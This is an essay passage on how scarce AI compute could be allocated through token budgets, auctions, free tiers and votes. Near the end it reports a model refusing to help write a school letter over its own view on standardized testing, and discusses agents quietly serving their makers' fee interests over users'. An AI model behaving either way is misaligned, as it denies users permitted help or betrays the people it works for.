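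The working systems deal with this in different ways. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000, and adjusts the total number of shares to the supply of food to keep prices fairly stable. Wharton's budgets expire each semester, because carrying them over would give students a reason to misreport what they want now. Mirage taxed savings above a project's baseline at 5% every four hours and redistributed the proceeds. At that rate, a project would lose half of the excess in a little over two days, not counting what it got back. A compute seller would probably want a much lower tax, so that the father could still save for a few months.

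A ban on resale would be hard to enforce, because Ana and Ben would both gain from a sale and Ana could run Ben's job from her account. The case for a ban is strongest if the tokens are meant to guarantee something specific, such as help with a medical question, that a person short of rent might sell and later regret. Open resale would also bring the agency's money back into the auction. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to exchange some virtual currency for ordinary money, and want regulators to ensure this doesn't defeat the currency's purpose.

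### Paying for more chips

Tokens don't pay for chips or electricity. Shneidman and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, since an institution that rarely uses a shared network has no reason to add machines in return for a currency it doesn't need. They suggest that researchers try bidding real money. They acknowledge that researchers dislike losing to richer colleagues, but point out that research grants may already have this effect.

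Artificial currencies can attract some supply from people who also want to buy. Bellagio eventually gave the proceeds of each sale to the institutions that owned the machines, and a food bank that offers surplus cereal receives the winning bidder's shares. Chipmakers have no such need for tokens. Meta would have to fund new data centers from subscriptions, advertising or other income, as it does its free tier.

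Token prices could still help Meta decide what to build. If a token bought far less time on the newest chips than on older ones, Meta would know that users cared about the difference, much as Feeding America learned about cereal. But Meta could not tell from these prices whether a new data center was worth its cost, because nobody would have compared tokens with dollars. Auctioning part of its capacity for money would give Meta that comparison and some revenue. Until it had built more capacity, though, every chip it moved to that auction would leave less compute for Ana to buy with her tokens.

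## A free allowance with an auction on top

Zuckerberg's plan combines a free version for everyone with an auction for people who want more, although Axios quotes his promise as "free or affordable access". Economists have worked out when such a mixture does better than an auction or equal shares alone. This depends mainly on what people's bids reveal about their needs and on who gets the auction revenue.

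### Equal shares or a price

Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market price with an equal ration for everyone. In his model, a person who faces a price p buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units. Here λ is again how much a dollar matters to her (1 on average), ε is how far her need is above or below average, and A and B are constants. Ideally, everyone would get the average share plus their own ε, which is what they would buy if a dollar mattered equally to all of them. A ration ignores ε, while a price lets λ distort what people get. Weitzman scored each method by its average squared distance from the ideal. If needs and incomes are unrelated, the price does better when

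Var(ε) > B²p² × Var(λ)

The left side is the variation in needs, and the right side is the variation in purchases that comes from income alone.

Suppose there are ten hours of compute a week per person, A is 20 and B is 1. All the hours then sell at a price of $10. Half the people need 4 hours more than average and half need 4 fewer. A dollar matters three times as much to the poor half (λ = 1.5) as to the rich half (λ = 0.5).

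| Hours per week | Ideal | Price | Equal ration | 8 free hours, rest auctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, high need | 14 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Poor, low need | 6 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Rich, high need | 14 | 19 | 10 | 16 |
| Rich, low need | 6 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Average squared error | | 25 | 16 | 12 |

Pricing leaves everyone 5 hours from their ideal allocation and rationing leaves them 4 hours from it, so rationing does better. If incomes were closer together, with λ at 1.2 and 0.8, pricing would leave everyone only 2 hours from their ideal and would do much better than rationing.

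Weitzman wrote in a footnote that a two-tier schedule could do better than either method, though it would be harder to introduce. The last column gives one version, close to Zuckerberg's. Everyone gets 8 free hours, and only rich people with high needs buy more, at $16 an hour. This version has the smallest error overall, but poor people with high needs, like the father with the ill daughter, get 8 hours instead of the 9 they would have bought at $10. That saves them $90 but leaves them further from the 14 hours they need.

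In a working paper of the same title, Weitzman (1974) measured people's benefit from the good instead of squared distances and arrived at the same condition. He put the condition in a form that a company could test. The price does better if differences among people with the same income account for more than half of the variation in purchases. These differences account for 39% in the first example and 80% in the second.

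Weitzman also noted that, other things being equal, a higher price favours rationing, because income differences then matter more. An auction would therefore be worst at getting compute to the people who need it most on the busiest afternoons, when prices would be highest and Meta would have most use for an auction.

His standard, which treats getting a good to those who need it as an end in itself, suits only some goods. Many societies treat medical care, education and legal aid this way, but few people would apply the standard to video editing.

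### What a low bid reveals

A company might be able to learn from bids without treating them as direct measures of benefit. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, considered a designer who cares about benefit, sees only bids, and knows the average benefit among people who would bid each amount. The designer can't give low bidders a better chance than high bidders, because the high bidders would then bid low as well.

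For bidders who otherwise look alike, the best method depends on how average benefit changes with the bid:

- If it rises throughout, an ordinary auction is best, even if the designer cares nothing about money.
- If it falls throughout, a lottery is best.
- If it falls and then rises, the designer should hold an auction with a minimum bid and give away what is left by lottery to those who bid less.
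- If it rises and then falls, the designer should set a maximum bid and draw lots among the people who reach it.

The third case resembles a free tier beside an auction. Suppose 30 people want one hour each and 20 hours are available. Ten people would pay $60 and gain 9 units of well-being on average. Ten would pay $20 and gain 4. The last ten would pay only $10 but gain 6, because many of them are poor and have serious needs. An auction produces 130 units of well-being and a lottery about 127. Selling ten hours at a minimum bid of $20 and raffling the other ten produces 140. Serving the $10 group ahead of the $20 group would produce 150, but the company cannot tell the two groups apart once people know the rule.

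The raffle also limits what the company can charge. Someone with an even chance of a free hour will pay at most half of what the hour is worth to them, so the $60 group would pay no more than $30.

Condorelli assumes that nobody can resell. If people could, a raffle winner from the $10 group would sell to somebody in the $20 group. The designer also needs evidence on how benefit varies with bids. The Ghanaian water filter experiment supports using an auction among those villagers, but bids from people with very different incomes could easily show the opposite pattern.

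Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gives a rule for how much inequality justifies rationing. He assumes that willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to some maximum and that everyone gets an equal share of the revenue in cash. The average welfare weight is set to 1, and ω is the average weight of people with a given willingness to pay. Each extra dollar of willingness to pay changes the social value of serving someone by 2 − ω. If ω never exceeds 2, serving higher bidders first is always right, so a price alone is best. If ω exceeds 2 for some people, adding a cheaper, rationed option can be better, depending on what supply costs.

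A weight of twice the average is hard to reach. A dollar is worth ten times as much to Ana as to Ben, but if half the population were like Ana and half like Ben, her weight would be only 1.8 times the average. Under Dworczak's assumptions, rationing would then not be justified even if bids revealed everyone's income. If only a quarter were like Ana and the rest like Ben, her weight would be 3.1 times the average, and rationing could be worthwhile.

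### Who gets the money

Weitzman left revenue out of his comparison but warned that it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He pointed out that it matters whether the money helps flood victims or goes to an oil billionaire.

Suppose 100 people each want one hour, 50 hours are available, and willingness to pay is spread evenly from $10 to $30. A dollar is worth the same to everyone, so inequality plays no part. In the mixed design, 30 people pay about $17 each for a guaranteed hour, and the other 70 draw lots for the remaining 20 hours.

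| | Users' gain after paying | Seller's revenue | Total if users share the revenue | Total if a dollar of revenue counts as 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Mixed design | $636 | $514 | $1,150 | $1,021 |
| Free lottery | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If users get the revenue back in equal cash payments, the auction is best for them as a group. If the seller keeps the revenue and nobody else benefits, users are four times better off with the lottery. A free tier beside a paid one is best between these cases, when a dollar of revenue counts for about 67 to 83 cents.

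*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) proves the general result behind this example. In its model, a designer allocates goods of different quality and can use observable facts about people, such as their income bracket. Within a group of people who look alike on those facts, those willing to pay least should get the lowest qualities free if a dollar is worth more, on average, in the group's hands than as revenue, and if everyone in the group is willing to pay something for the good. Higher qualities then cost less than they would in an ordinary market, because buyers can take the free version instead.

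Making everything free requires the stronger condition that giving one unit of the best quality to a random member of the group is worth at least as much as the revenue from selling it to the highest bidder. This is never true if the designer can pay cash to that group. But even when the revenue goes back to the group, some rationing can be worthwhile if low bids are a strong enough sign of hardship.

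Akbarpour and colleagues also find that it is never best to charge a whole group a low price that everyone would pay and then ration the good among them. If rationing the whole group is justified, the price should be zero. This supports the "free" in "free or affordable", although a small charge might discourage waste, an effect their model leaves out.

Meta's profit could count for less than users' money if it only makes shareholders richer. If Meta spent it on data centers that lowered later prices, a dollar of revenue could be worth much more. There is little reason to subsidise the advertising agency, unlike the father. Akbarpour and colleagues expect that when the buyers are companies, revenue will usually be worth far more than the buyers' gains, so selling at the market price is best.

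Sharing revenue can also justify a price above cost. Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to $100, an hour costs $25 to provide, and welfare weights fall steadily from 2 for people who would pay nothing to 0 for those who would pay $100. Dworczak's formula gives a best price of $50. Half the people buy an hour, and everyone gets $12.50, whether they buy or not.

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, derived a similar tax for markets with many buyers and sellers. If one side is poorer than the other, buyers should pay more than sellers receive, and the difference should go to the poorer side in equal cash payments. If inequality within one side is large and people's market choices reveal it, capping the price and rationing may be better. In a compute market, cash payments to every user would encourage people to open extra accounts, as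 equal token budgets would.

### Buying more on top

Zuckerberg's design would let people use the free version and then buy more, which economists call topping up. Food stamps allow this, since recipients can add their own cash at the shop. Public housing generally doesn't, because tenants can't add private rooms to a public apartment.

Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, studied public programmes that participants can't top up with private purchases. People can either join the programme or buy any amount at cost in a competitive market. The programme can give goods away but can't pay cash. It can improve on the market alone exactly when somebody's welfare weight is higher than the value of a dollar of the programme's budget.

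When people who would buy less deserve more weight, the best programme includes a free option in two cases. The first is when the average person's weight is higher than the value of the programme's money. The second is when the average weight isn't higher, but the programme would ideally pay its smallest users in cash. Because it can't, it gives them a free amount instead. The second case arises because people can leave for the private market, so the programme has to offer enough to keep them.

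Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, extend the analysis to people who can take a subsidised amount and buy more on top of it. A subsidy meant for light users then also reaches all heavier users, so the planner has to compare the value of the programme's money with the average weight of both groups together.

For example, suppose light, medium and heavy users are equally numerous and have welfare weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and a dollar of the programme's budget is worth 1. If users can't top up, a programme for light users is worthwhile, since 1.5 is more than 1. If users can top up, the benefit reaches all three groups, whose average weight is 0.9, and the programme is no longer worthwhile. If a dollar of the budget were worth only 0.8, some free amount would be worthwhile either way. But allowing people to top up would generally reduce the free amount or leave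 it unchanged, and shift consumption from light users to heavier ones.

If weights became more unequal but kept the same average, the best programme with topping up would shrink or stay the same size, because more of the subsidy would go to people who need it less. Without topping up, the case for a free option would become stronger.

None of this applies if heavier users deserve more weight, as Kang and Watt expect in disability care. The subsidy then reaches the right people, and the best programme is the same whether or not they can top up. With compute, either light or heavy users could deserve more weight. People in richer countries use Claude more, which suggests that light users are often poorer. But the father would be a heavy user while he researched his daughter's illness, so a small free allowance could run out when he needed it most.

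Preventing people from topping up would be difficult in any case, since Meta can't stop them from buying from its competitors. Kang and Watt's model also assumes that the private market can supply any amount at a constant cost, but the supply of chips is fixed on a busy afternoon. Every free hour therefore leaves one fewer to auction and raises the price for people who need more than the allowance.

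### Free tiers in practice

Companies offer free tiers for commercial reasons, such as attracting future subscribers, and somebody else has to pay for them. Meta plans to use purchase fees from Muse, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertising for free ChatGPT users in the United States. Both depend on persuading users to buy things, so Ben's free account is worth more to the company than Ana's. Purchasing power could therefore influence even the free version.

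Free tiers have usually allowed less use than paid ones and relied more on weaker models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version. Subscribers paying $20 a month soon had a limit of 160 messages every three hours, about 27 times as many per hour. These limits change often, and they don't measure how much compute each answer uses.

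Akbarpour and colleagues' results suggest a different arrangement for groups whose eligibility a company can check, such as students from poor families. If such a group gets free goods, they should typically be of middling quality. The best and worst versions should go to paying customers, because they sort themselves by price, while only average quality matters for the free group. This reasoning doesn't extend to a free tier open to everyone, because a better free version would also attract people who would otherwise pay.

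Free users have often been the first to lose out in a shortage. In March 2025, high demand led OpenAI to delay ChatGPT's new image generator for free users, while subscribers could already use it. That August, Sam Altman said OpenAI would prioritize scarce compute for paying ChatGPT users, then for existing commitments to software developers, and then for improvements to the free tier. Companies sometimes limit paying customers too. The same month, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers after some had run its coding tool around the clock.

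Condorelli's design also serves high bidders first, but its minimum bid prevents the company from selling every hour to people who would pay only slightly more than the rest. Meta would need a similar limit to keep its free version useful at peak times. It could reserve a fixed share of its chips for free users, or guarantee each of them a set number of tokens a day and auction only the remainder.

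### Public compute and duties on sellers

Under either approach, Meta would still choose the size of the allowance. Goodman wants to take some of these decisions away from the companies. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. She also draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1984 book *Technologies of Freedom*, which supported leaving new media mostly free of government control but accepted that the underlying networks might need rules on access. Goodman thinks compute might need such rules too.

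Her access duties would include common carriage, the rule that a network must serve all customers on equal terms. The rule would stop Meta from shutting a competitor out of its auction. It would do little to help the father, since an auction that treats every dollar equally already complies.

Disclosure would help him indirectly. If Meta had to publish how much capacity went to free users, bidders and its own advertising systems, outsiders could check whether the free share shrank as auction prices rose. They would need hourly figures, because an annual average could hide cuts at busy times.

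Goodman's civic compute credits would give groups such as nonprofits and schools a share of each new data center. The credits would be allocated using observable facts about the recipients instead of their bids, as Akbarpour and colleagues' designer can do. A clinic could use its credits to help patients who would never win an auction. However, the data center's owner would have less capacity to sell and might build less or charge other customers more. Goodman doesn't say how large the share should be or whether recipients could sell credits they didn't need. If they could, a school with little use for compute could raise money by selling its credits, but the capacity would go back to the highest bidder.

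Existing public schemes mostly serve researchers. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with compute and other resources from federal agencies and private companies. Researchers and teachers apply, and reviewers decide which projects get time. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities with more than $400 million in public and private funding, is building shared computers for research in the state. Goodman imagines a network of such state systems that no company controls.

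Reviewing applications has some of the drawbacks of the FCC's old hearings, but a researcher doesn't need to outbid an advertising agency, and reviewers can consider benefits to people who would never take part in an auction, such as future patients. Reviewers can handle a few thousand research projects a year, but not the billions of small requests people send to chatbots. For those, a public scheme would need a simple allowance, and legislators would have to decide how much tax money to spend on it.

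## Votes instead of bids

The size of a free allowance applies to everyone, so no user can settle it by buying more compute. Users could vote on it instead. In an ordinary vote, Ana's ballot counts as much as Ben's, and people who never pay Meta anything can take part. Users could also vote on questions that an auction can't decide, such as whether advertising agencies may bid against individuals. Researchers in social choice, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, have found that voting has serious problems too.

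### Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

With only two options, majority rule treats all voters and both options equally, and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Choosing among three is harder. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Suppose these voters are a council of Meta's users who have to choose one use for some spare compute.

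| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free allowance | Research | Schools |
| 4 | Free allowance | Schools | Research |
| 9 | Research | Schools | Free allowance |
| 4 | Schools | Free allowance | Research |
| 2 | Schools | Research | Free allowance |

A majority prefers the allowance to research (12 to 11), research to schools (13 to 10), and schools to the allowance (15 to 8). These preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to another.

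The winner therefore depends on the voting method. Under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, schools win with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates schools, which have the fewest first places, and the allowance then beats research. The ranked pairs method discards the narrowest majority, so research wins.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, can avoid this kind of trouble while meeting two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too, and the group's choice between A and B must not depend on what people think of C. His theorem applies to methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group.

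In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar result about honest voting. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides or somebody will sometimes gain by misstating their ranking. In the example, the allowance wins under instant runoff, and the nine research supporters get their last choice. If two of them put schools first, research drops out instead and schools beat the allowance 15 to 8, a result all nine prefer.

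This theorem doesn't apply to some questions. Suppose three users want Meta to reserve 10%, 40% and 60% of its chips for free users, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own answer. If Meta uses the median, the result is 40%, and the first user can't lower it by answering 0%. If Meta used the average, that answer would lower the result from 37% to 33%. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use chance. If Meta draws one voter at random and follows her ranking, she has no reason to misstate it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of how to train AI on feedback without rewarding strategic answers.

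### How auctions avoid the theorems

A second-price auction can be truthful and have no dictator because it doesn't meet the theorems' assumptions. Arrow allowed only rankings, whereas a seller can compare Ben's $499 with Ana's $198. Gibbard and Satterthwaite let people have any preferences, but auction theory assumes that each bidder cares only about what she gets and pays, and would rather pay less. This is why charging people for the value others lose because of their bids can make honest bidding worthwhile.

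Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that asking people how strongly they feel doesn't solve Arrow's problem unless one person's answers can be compared with another's. An auction avoids the problem by using money as the common scale. That assumption is the one in dispute, because it gives Ben's benefit ten times the weight of Ana's.

### Seven votes for 49 credits

Suppose the father wants Meta to reserve some compute for medical research. Six other users mildly oppose this because they would wait slightly longer for answers. In a majority vote he loses 6 to 1, even if he cares more than all six together.

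Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care. Each voter has a budget of credits to divide among many questions, and casting v votes on one question takes v² credits. The six opponents cast one vote each, using 1 credit apiece. The father casts seven, using 49 credits, and the reserve passes by 7 votes to 6. This leaves him with far fewer credits than his opponents for the other questions.

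The square makes each additional vote more expensive. The father's second vote costs 3 credits and his seventh costs 13. A voter will keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. If the outcome is worth w to her and an extra vote has a probability p of changing it, she gains about p × w from that vote and pays about 2v for it, so she buys

v = p × w / 2

votes. Someone who cares seven times as much therefore buys seven times as many, as long as everyone has the same p. If every vote cost one credit, people would have a reason to spend everything on the question they cared about most.

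Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analysed a version in which people buy votes with money. They found that voters would differ in their chance of changing the result, but that the outcome still becomes efficient as the number of voters grows. Efficient again means that the side willing to pay more in total wins.

Wealth therefore affects the result again. Suppose the father cares seven times as much as each opponent, but a dollar is worth ten times as much to him as to them. He is then willing to pay only 0.7 times as much as each of them, so he buys 0.7 votes for every vote that an opponent buys, and the reserve loses 6 to 0.7. Because the cost rises with the square of the number of votes, somebody must spend 100 times as much to get ten times as many votes, but a person to whom a dollar matters a tenth as much will be willing to spend that much more for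 the same benefit.

Giving every voter an equal budget of credits solves this problem. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) attributes the idea to the legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who proposed it in 2017 to eliminate the influence of wealth. But like tokens in an auction, credits show only how much a question matters to someone compared with the other questions on the ballot.

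### Colorado's budget polls

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to prioritize spending bills that were competing for the same $40 million, The Colorado Sun reported. In 2021, Democrats in both chambers ranked more than 80 bills for a $50 million budget, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. With 100 credits, a legislator could cast ten votes for one bill or five votes for each of four. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022.

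RadicalxChange, which promotes the method and built the software, says the polls gave party leaders a clear list of priorities. That doesn't show the list was better than one from an ordinary vote. The results were only advisory, and RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* acknowledges that leaders sometimes overrode a low ranking when they considered a bill critical.

The voting was secret, and in January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that this violated the state's open meetings law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). House Democrats had a new process by April, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. Secrecy lets a legislator rank a colleague's bill low without starting a quarrel, but it also hides her choices from the people she represents. Users voting only for themselves would not owe anyone an explanation of their choices.

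### Gitcoin's donors and their fake accounts

A related method, quadratic funding, decides how much money a shared project gets. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used it since 2019. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the formula awards it

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project with 100 donors who give $1 each would get $10,000, while a project with one $100 donor would get only $100. The additional $9,900 comes from a matching pool funded by companies and foundations. The pool is limited, so Gitcoin scales the subsidies down to fit.

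With ordinary donations, donors may ignore the benefit to everyone else and give too little, a problem the formula addresses. In theory, selfish donors under the formula give until one more dollar for the project would bring them one dollar of benefit in total. Richer donors still have more influence because donors measure that benefit in money. Gitcoin's rounds grew from $38,000 in 2019 to $4.4 million in the fifteenth round, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*.

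Donors can exploit the matching by working together. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives an example with unlimited matching, in which two people each have a project and $100. They agree to split their money equally between the two projects. Each project then gets (√50 + √50)² = $200, so both people double their money. If one of them breaks the agreement, the other gets back only $50. If ten people each gave $10 to all ten of their projects, they would get $1,000 each.

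Someone with 100 fake accounts doesn't need partners, since donating $1 from each would turn $100 into $10,000. In its fourteenth round, in 2022, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors as fake. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* puts the likely number of fakes closer to 9,900, so thousands of the flagged accounts probably belonged to real people. Gitcoin estimates that ignoring the flagged accounts protected $879,000 in matching funds. Many of the fake donors were apparently hoping for free cryptocurrency rather than trying to divert the subsidy, but they still distorted the result.

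Genuine supporters can distort quadratic funding too. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects too much, and one called it a "popularity contest". Weyl, who had helped invent the original formula, worked with colleagues to design a replacement that raises a project's subsidy only when people from different groups support it. In Gitcoin's version, a group consists of people who donated to the same project.

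All eight managers thought the new formula distributed money better, and 32 of the next 38 rounds used it, either alone or mixed with the old one. One manager noted that the new formula also penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion. Some worried that donors and projects would have less reason to take part.

Gitcoin now combines quadratic funding with several other methods. In October 2025, about 1,286 donors gave $36,657 in two rounds that had $300,000 in matching funds. According to Gitcoin, reviews of the rounds concluded that quadratic funding alone was not enough to reach less visible infrastructure.

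A compute seller would have to prevent fake accounts before using quadratic voting. If the father spread his 49 credits over 49 accounts, he could cast 49 votes instead of seven.

### Public input into a model's rules

Votes can also influence how an AI model behaves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the team turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

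*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step toward more democratic alignment, but points out that the principles most participants chose would govern everyone else. The team tried to limit this by leaving out statements that divided the two main opinion groups. One omitted statement was that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences. Omitting it kept either group from being governed by a rule it disliked, but also left unresolved the kind of conflict that arises when Ana and Ben want the same compute.

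Even a popular principle might have little effect on the model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

Other companies have asked the public too. In late 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. Each company decided what to do with the answers.

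### Training on people's comparisons

AI companies also learn from people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

When raters disagree, this process works like an election whose voting rule nobody deliberately chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count does, favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Under less ideal conditions, a reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the same limited formula has to fit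 all the comparisons.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose whose feedback to use, what form it takes and which rule combines it. They expect this to make AI fairer, reduce blind spots and win wider acceptance. They also warn that adding near-identical options can change the outcome. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. The Borda count is vulnerable to similar distortions. The problem could arise with chatbots because they often produce several versions of the same answer.

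Comparisons also reveal little about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this can cost. They assume that each answer gives a user a benefit u between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

A higher β means that people choose the answer that benefits them more reliably.

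Suppose β is 5, and a chatbot can give a detailed medical answer or a short one. A fifth of users would gain 1 from the detailed answer and nothing from the short one. The rest would gain 0.1 from the short answer and nothing from the detailed one. The users who need the detail choose it 99% of the time. The others have only a weak preference, so they choose the short answer 62% of the time. Each answer wins about half the comparisons, although the detailed one has an average benefit of 0.20 and the short one only 0.08.

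A developer who sees only these results can't tell which answer is better. If there were many answers like the short one, the developer would nearly always pick one of them. Gölz and colleagues prove that any method that gets one comparison per user can fall short of the best possible average benefit by a factor of about β/2, or 2.5 in this case. Standard RLHF can fall short by a factor of β or more when β is large, and the factor can grow exponentially if the developer also keeps the new model close to the original, as developers usually do.

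A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the β/2 limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would, on average, beat in comparisons. If the 23 council members were raters and their three options were answers to a prompt, the chatbot would give the research answer 64% of the time, the allowance answer 27% and the schools answer 9%.

Gölz and colleagues' results are worst cases and don't show how much benefit real chatbots lose. Their exponential example also relies on raters comparing different answers from those the original model tends to give. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call RLHF with limits on extreme reward scores a "decent utilitarian aligner". Some people can still get poor results when the average is good, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to groups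 of users.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness to bids, because they leave out money but also lose most of the information about how much people care. Slightly more feedback could help a lot. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population.

### Turnout, agendas and minorities

Meta, then named Facebook, used to let users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the proposed changes. Turnout was less than 0.1% of roughly a billion users, so the company went ahead with the changes, including one that ended user voting.

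People who vote may also have more free time or stronger opinions than those who don't. A random sample would reduce this problem. If Meta asked 1,000 randomly chosen users a yes-or-no question and all of them answered, the result would usually be within about 3 percentage points of what all users thought. Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select members to represent the population.

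Whoever sets the agenda has power too. If the chair of the 23-member council puts two of the options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the option she holds back always wins, because the majorities form a cycle. If she starts with the allowance against research, for example, the allowance wins and then loses to schools. Meta could also leave an option off the ballot, such as taking compute from its advertising systems.

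Majorities can vote to take compute away from minorities. Speakers of widely used languages, for example, might decide that serving everyone else isn't worth the compute. Quadratic voting gives minorities only limited protection. With 100 credits, nobody can cast more than ten votes on a question, so a minority smaller than one in eleven will lose even if its members spend all their credits and each of their opponents casts a single vote. Families affected by a rare illness are a much smaller group than that. An auction has an advantage for them, because the father can buy an hour of compute without convincing anyone else that his daughter's illness matters. If the auction used equal token budgets, he could do so even if he were poor.

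People can't vote on each request either. If each of a billion daily requests needed 100 votes, and each vote took ten seconds, the job would take about 35 million people working eight hours a day, and they would have to read strangers' private questions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest simulating such votes with a model that predicts how a representative group would rate the possible answers. This could help a chatbot choose what to tell the father. It would be less suitable for deciding whether his request goes ahead of the translator's, because the model would have to estimate how urgent each request is, which the person making it already knows.

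### Rules by vote, requests by price

Votes are best suited to rules that apply to everyone and change slowly. Users could vote on whether firms may bid against individuals, or whether people with serious illnesses should get extra tokens. Voting would work especially well for setting the share of chips reserved for free users, because Meta could use the median answer, so nobody would gain by exaggerating. Prices, in money or tokens, work better for decisions that depend on what one person knows, such as whether a student's video can wait until midnight.

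The rules users vote for would also affect the prices, since a larger free share leaves less compute to auction. Free users would probably outnumber paying ones, and could vote for a share so large that Meta could no longer afford to replace its chips. Meta might therefore put only affordable options on the ballot. Voters would need to see its costs and revenue to know whether it could afford a larger free share than the ballot offered.

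## Personal agents, unequal compute and the alignment of AI

A vote on a model's rules produces one set of rules for everybody, and Zuckerberg thinks no single set could work. In Meta's essay, he argues that people's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could never be "benevolent to everyone". He proposes instead that each person have an agent aligned to them, within legal and safety limits. These agents would compete and check one another, much as the institutions of a democracy do, and nobody would become powerful enough to dominate the rest.

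His example of the alternative is a leading model that refused to help write a school's letter to prospective parents because it considered standardized testing unethical. He has a point, because reasonable people disagree about testing and the company that trained the model had no special authority to settle the matter for a school. But a personal agent acts only on what its own user wants. When two users want incompatible things, something else has to determine the outcome, and if Meta auctions compute, that may be how much each user can pay.

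### Whether mass adoption would prove alignment

Zuckerberg reasons that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent that acts against their interests, so billions will adopt agents only if companies make them trustworthy. Once billions are using and scrutinising them, he says, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is plausible for failures that users can see, but an agent might also serve people badly without their noticing.

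Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made deals without consulting their users. In two of the four parallel markets, each person's agent ran on a randomly chosen model, either Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

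Haiku was less capable but wasn't serving anyone else's interests, and a user can easily overlook a difference of a few dollars in the price of a second-hand bicycle. But an agent that steered its user toward a slightly worse deal because its maker earned a fee would look much the same to the user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. The purchase fees that Meta plans for Muse would give Meta such an interest.

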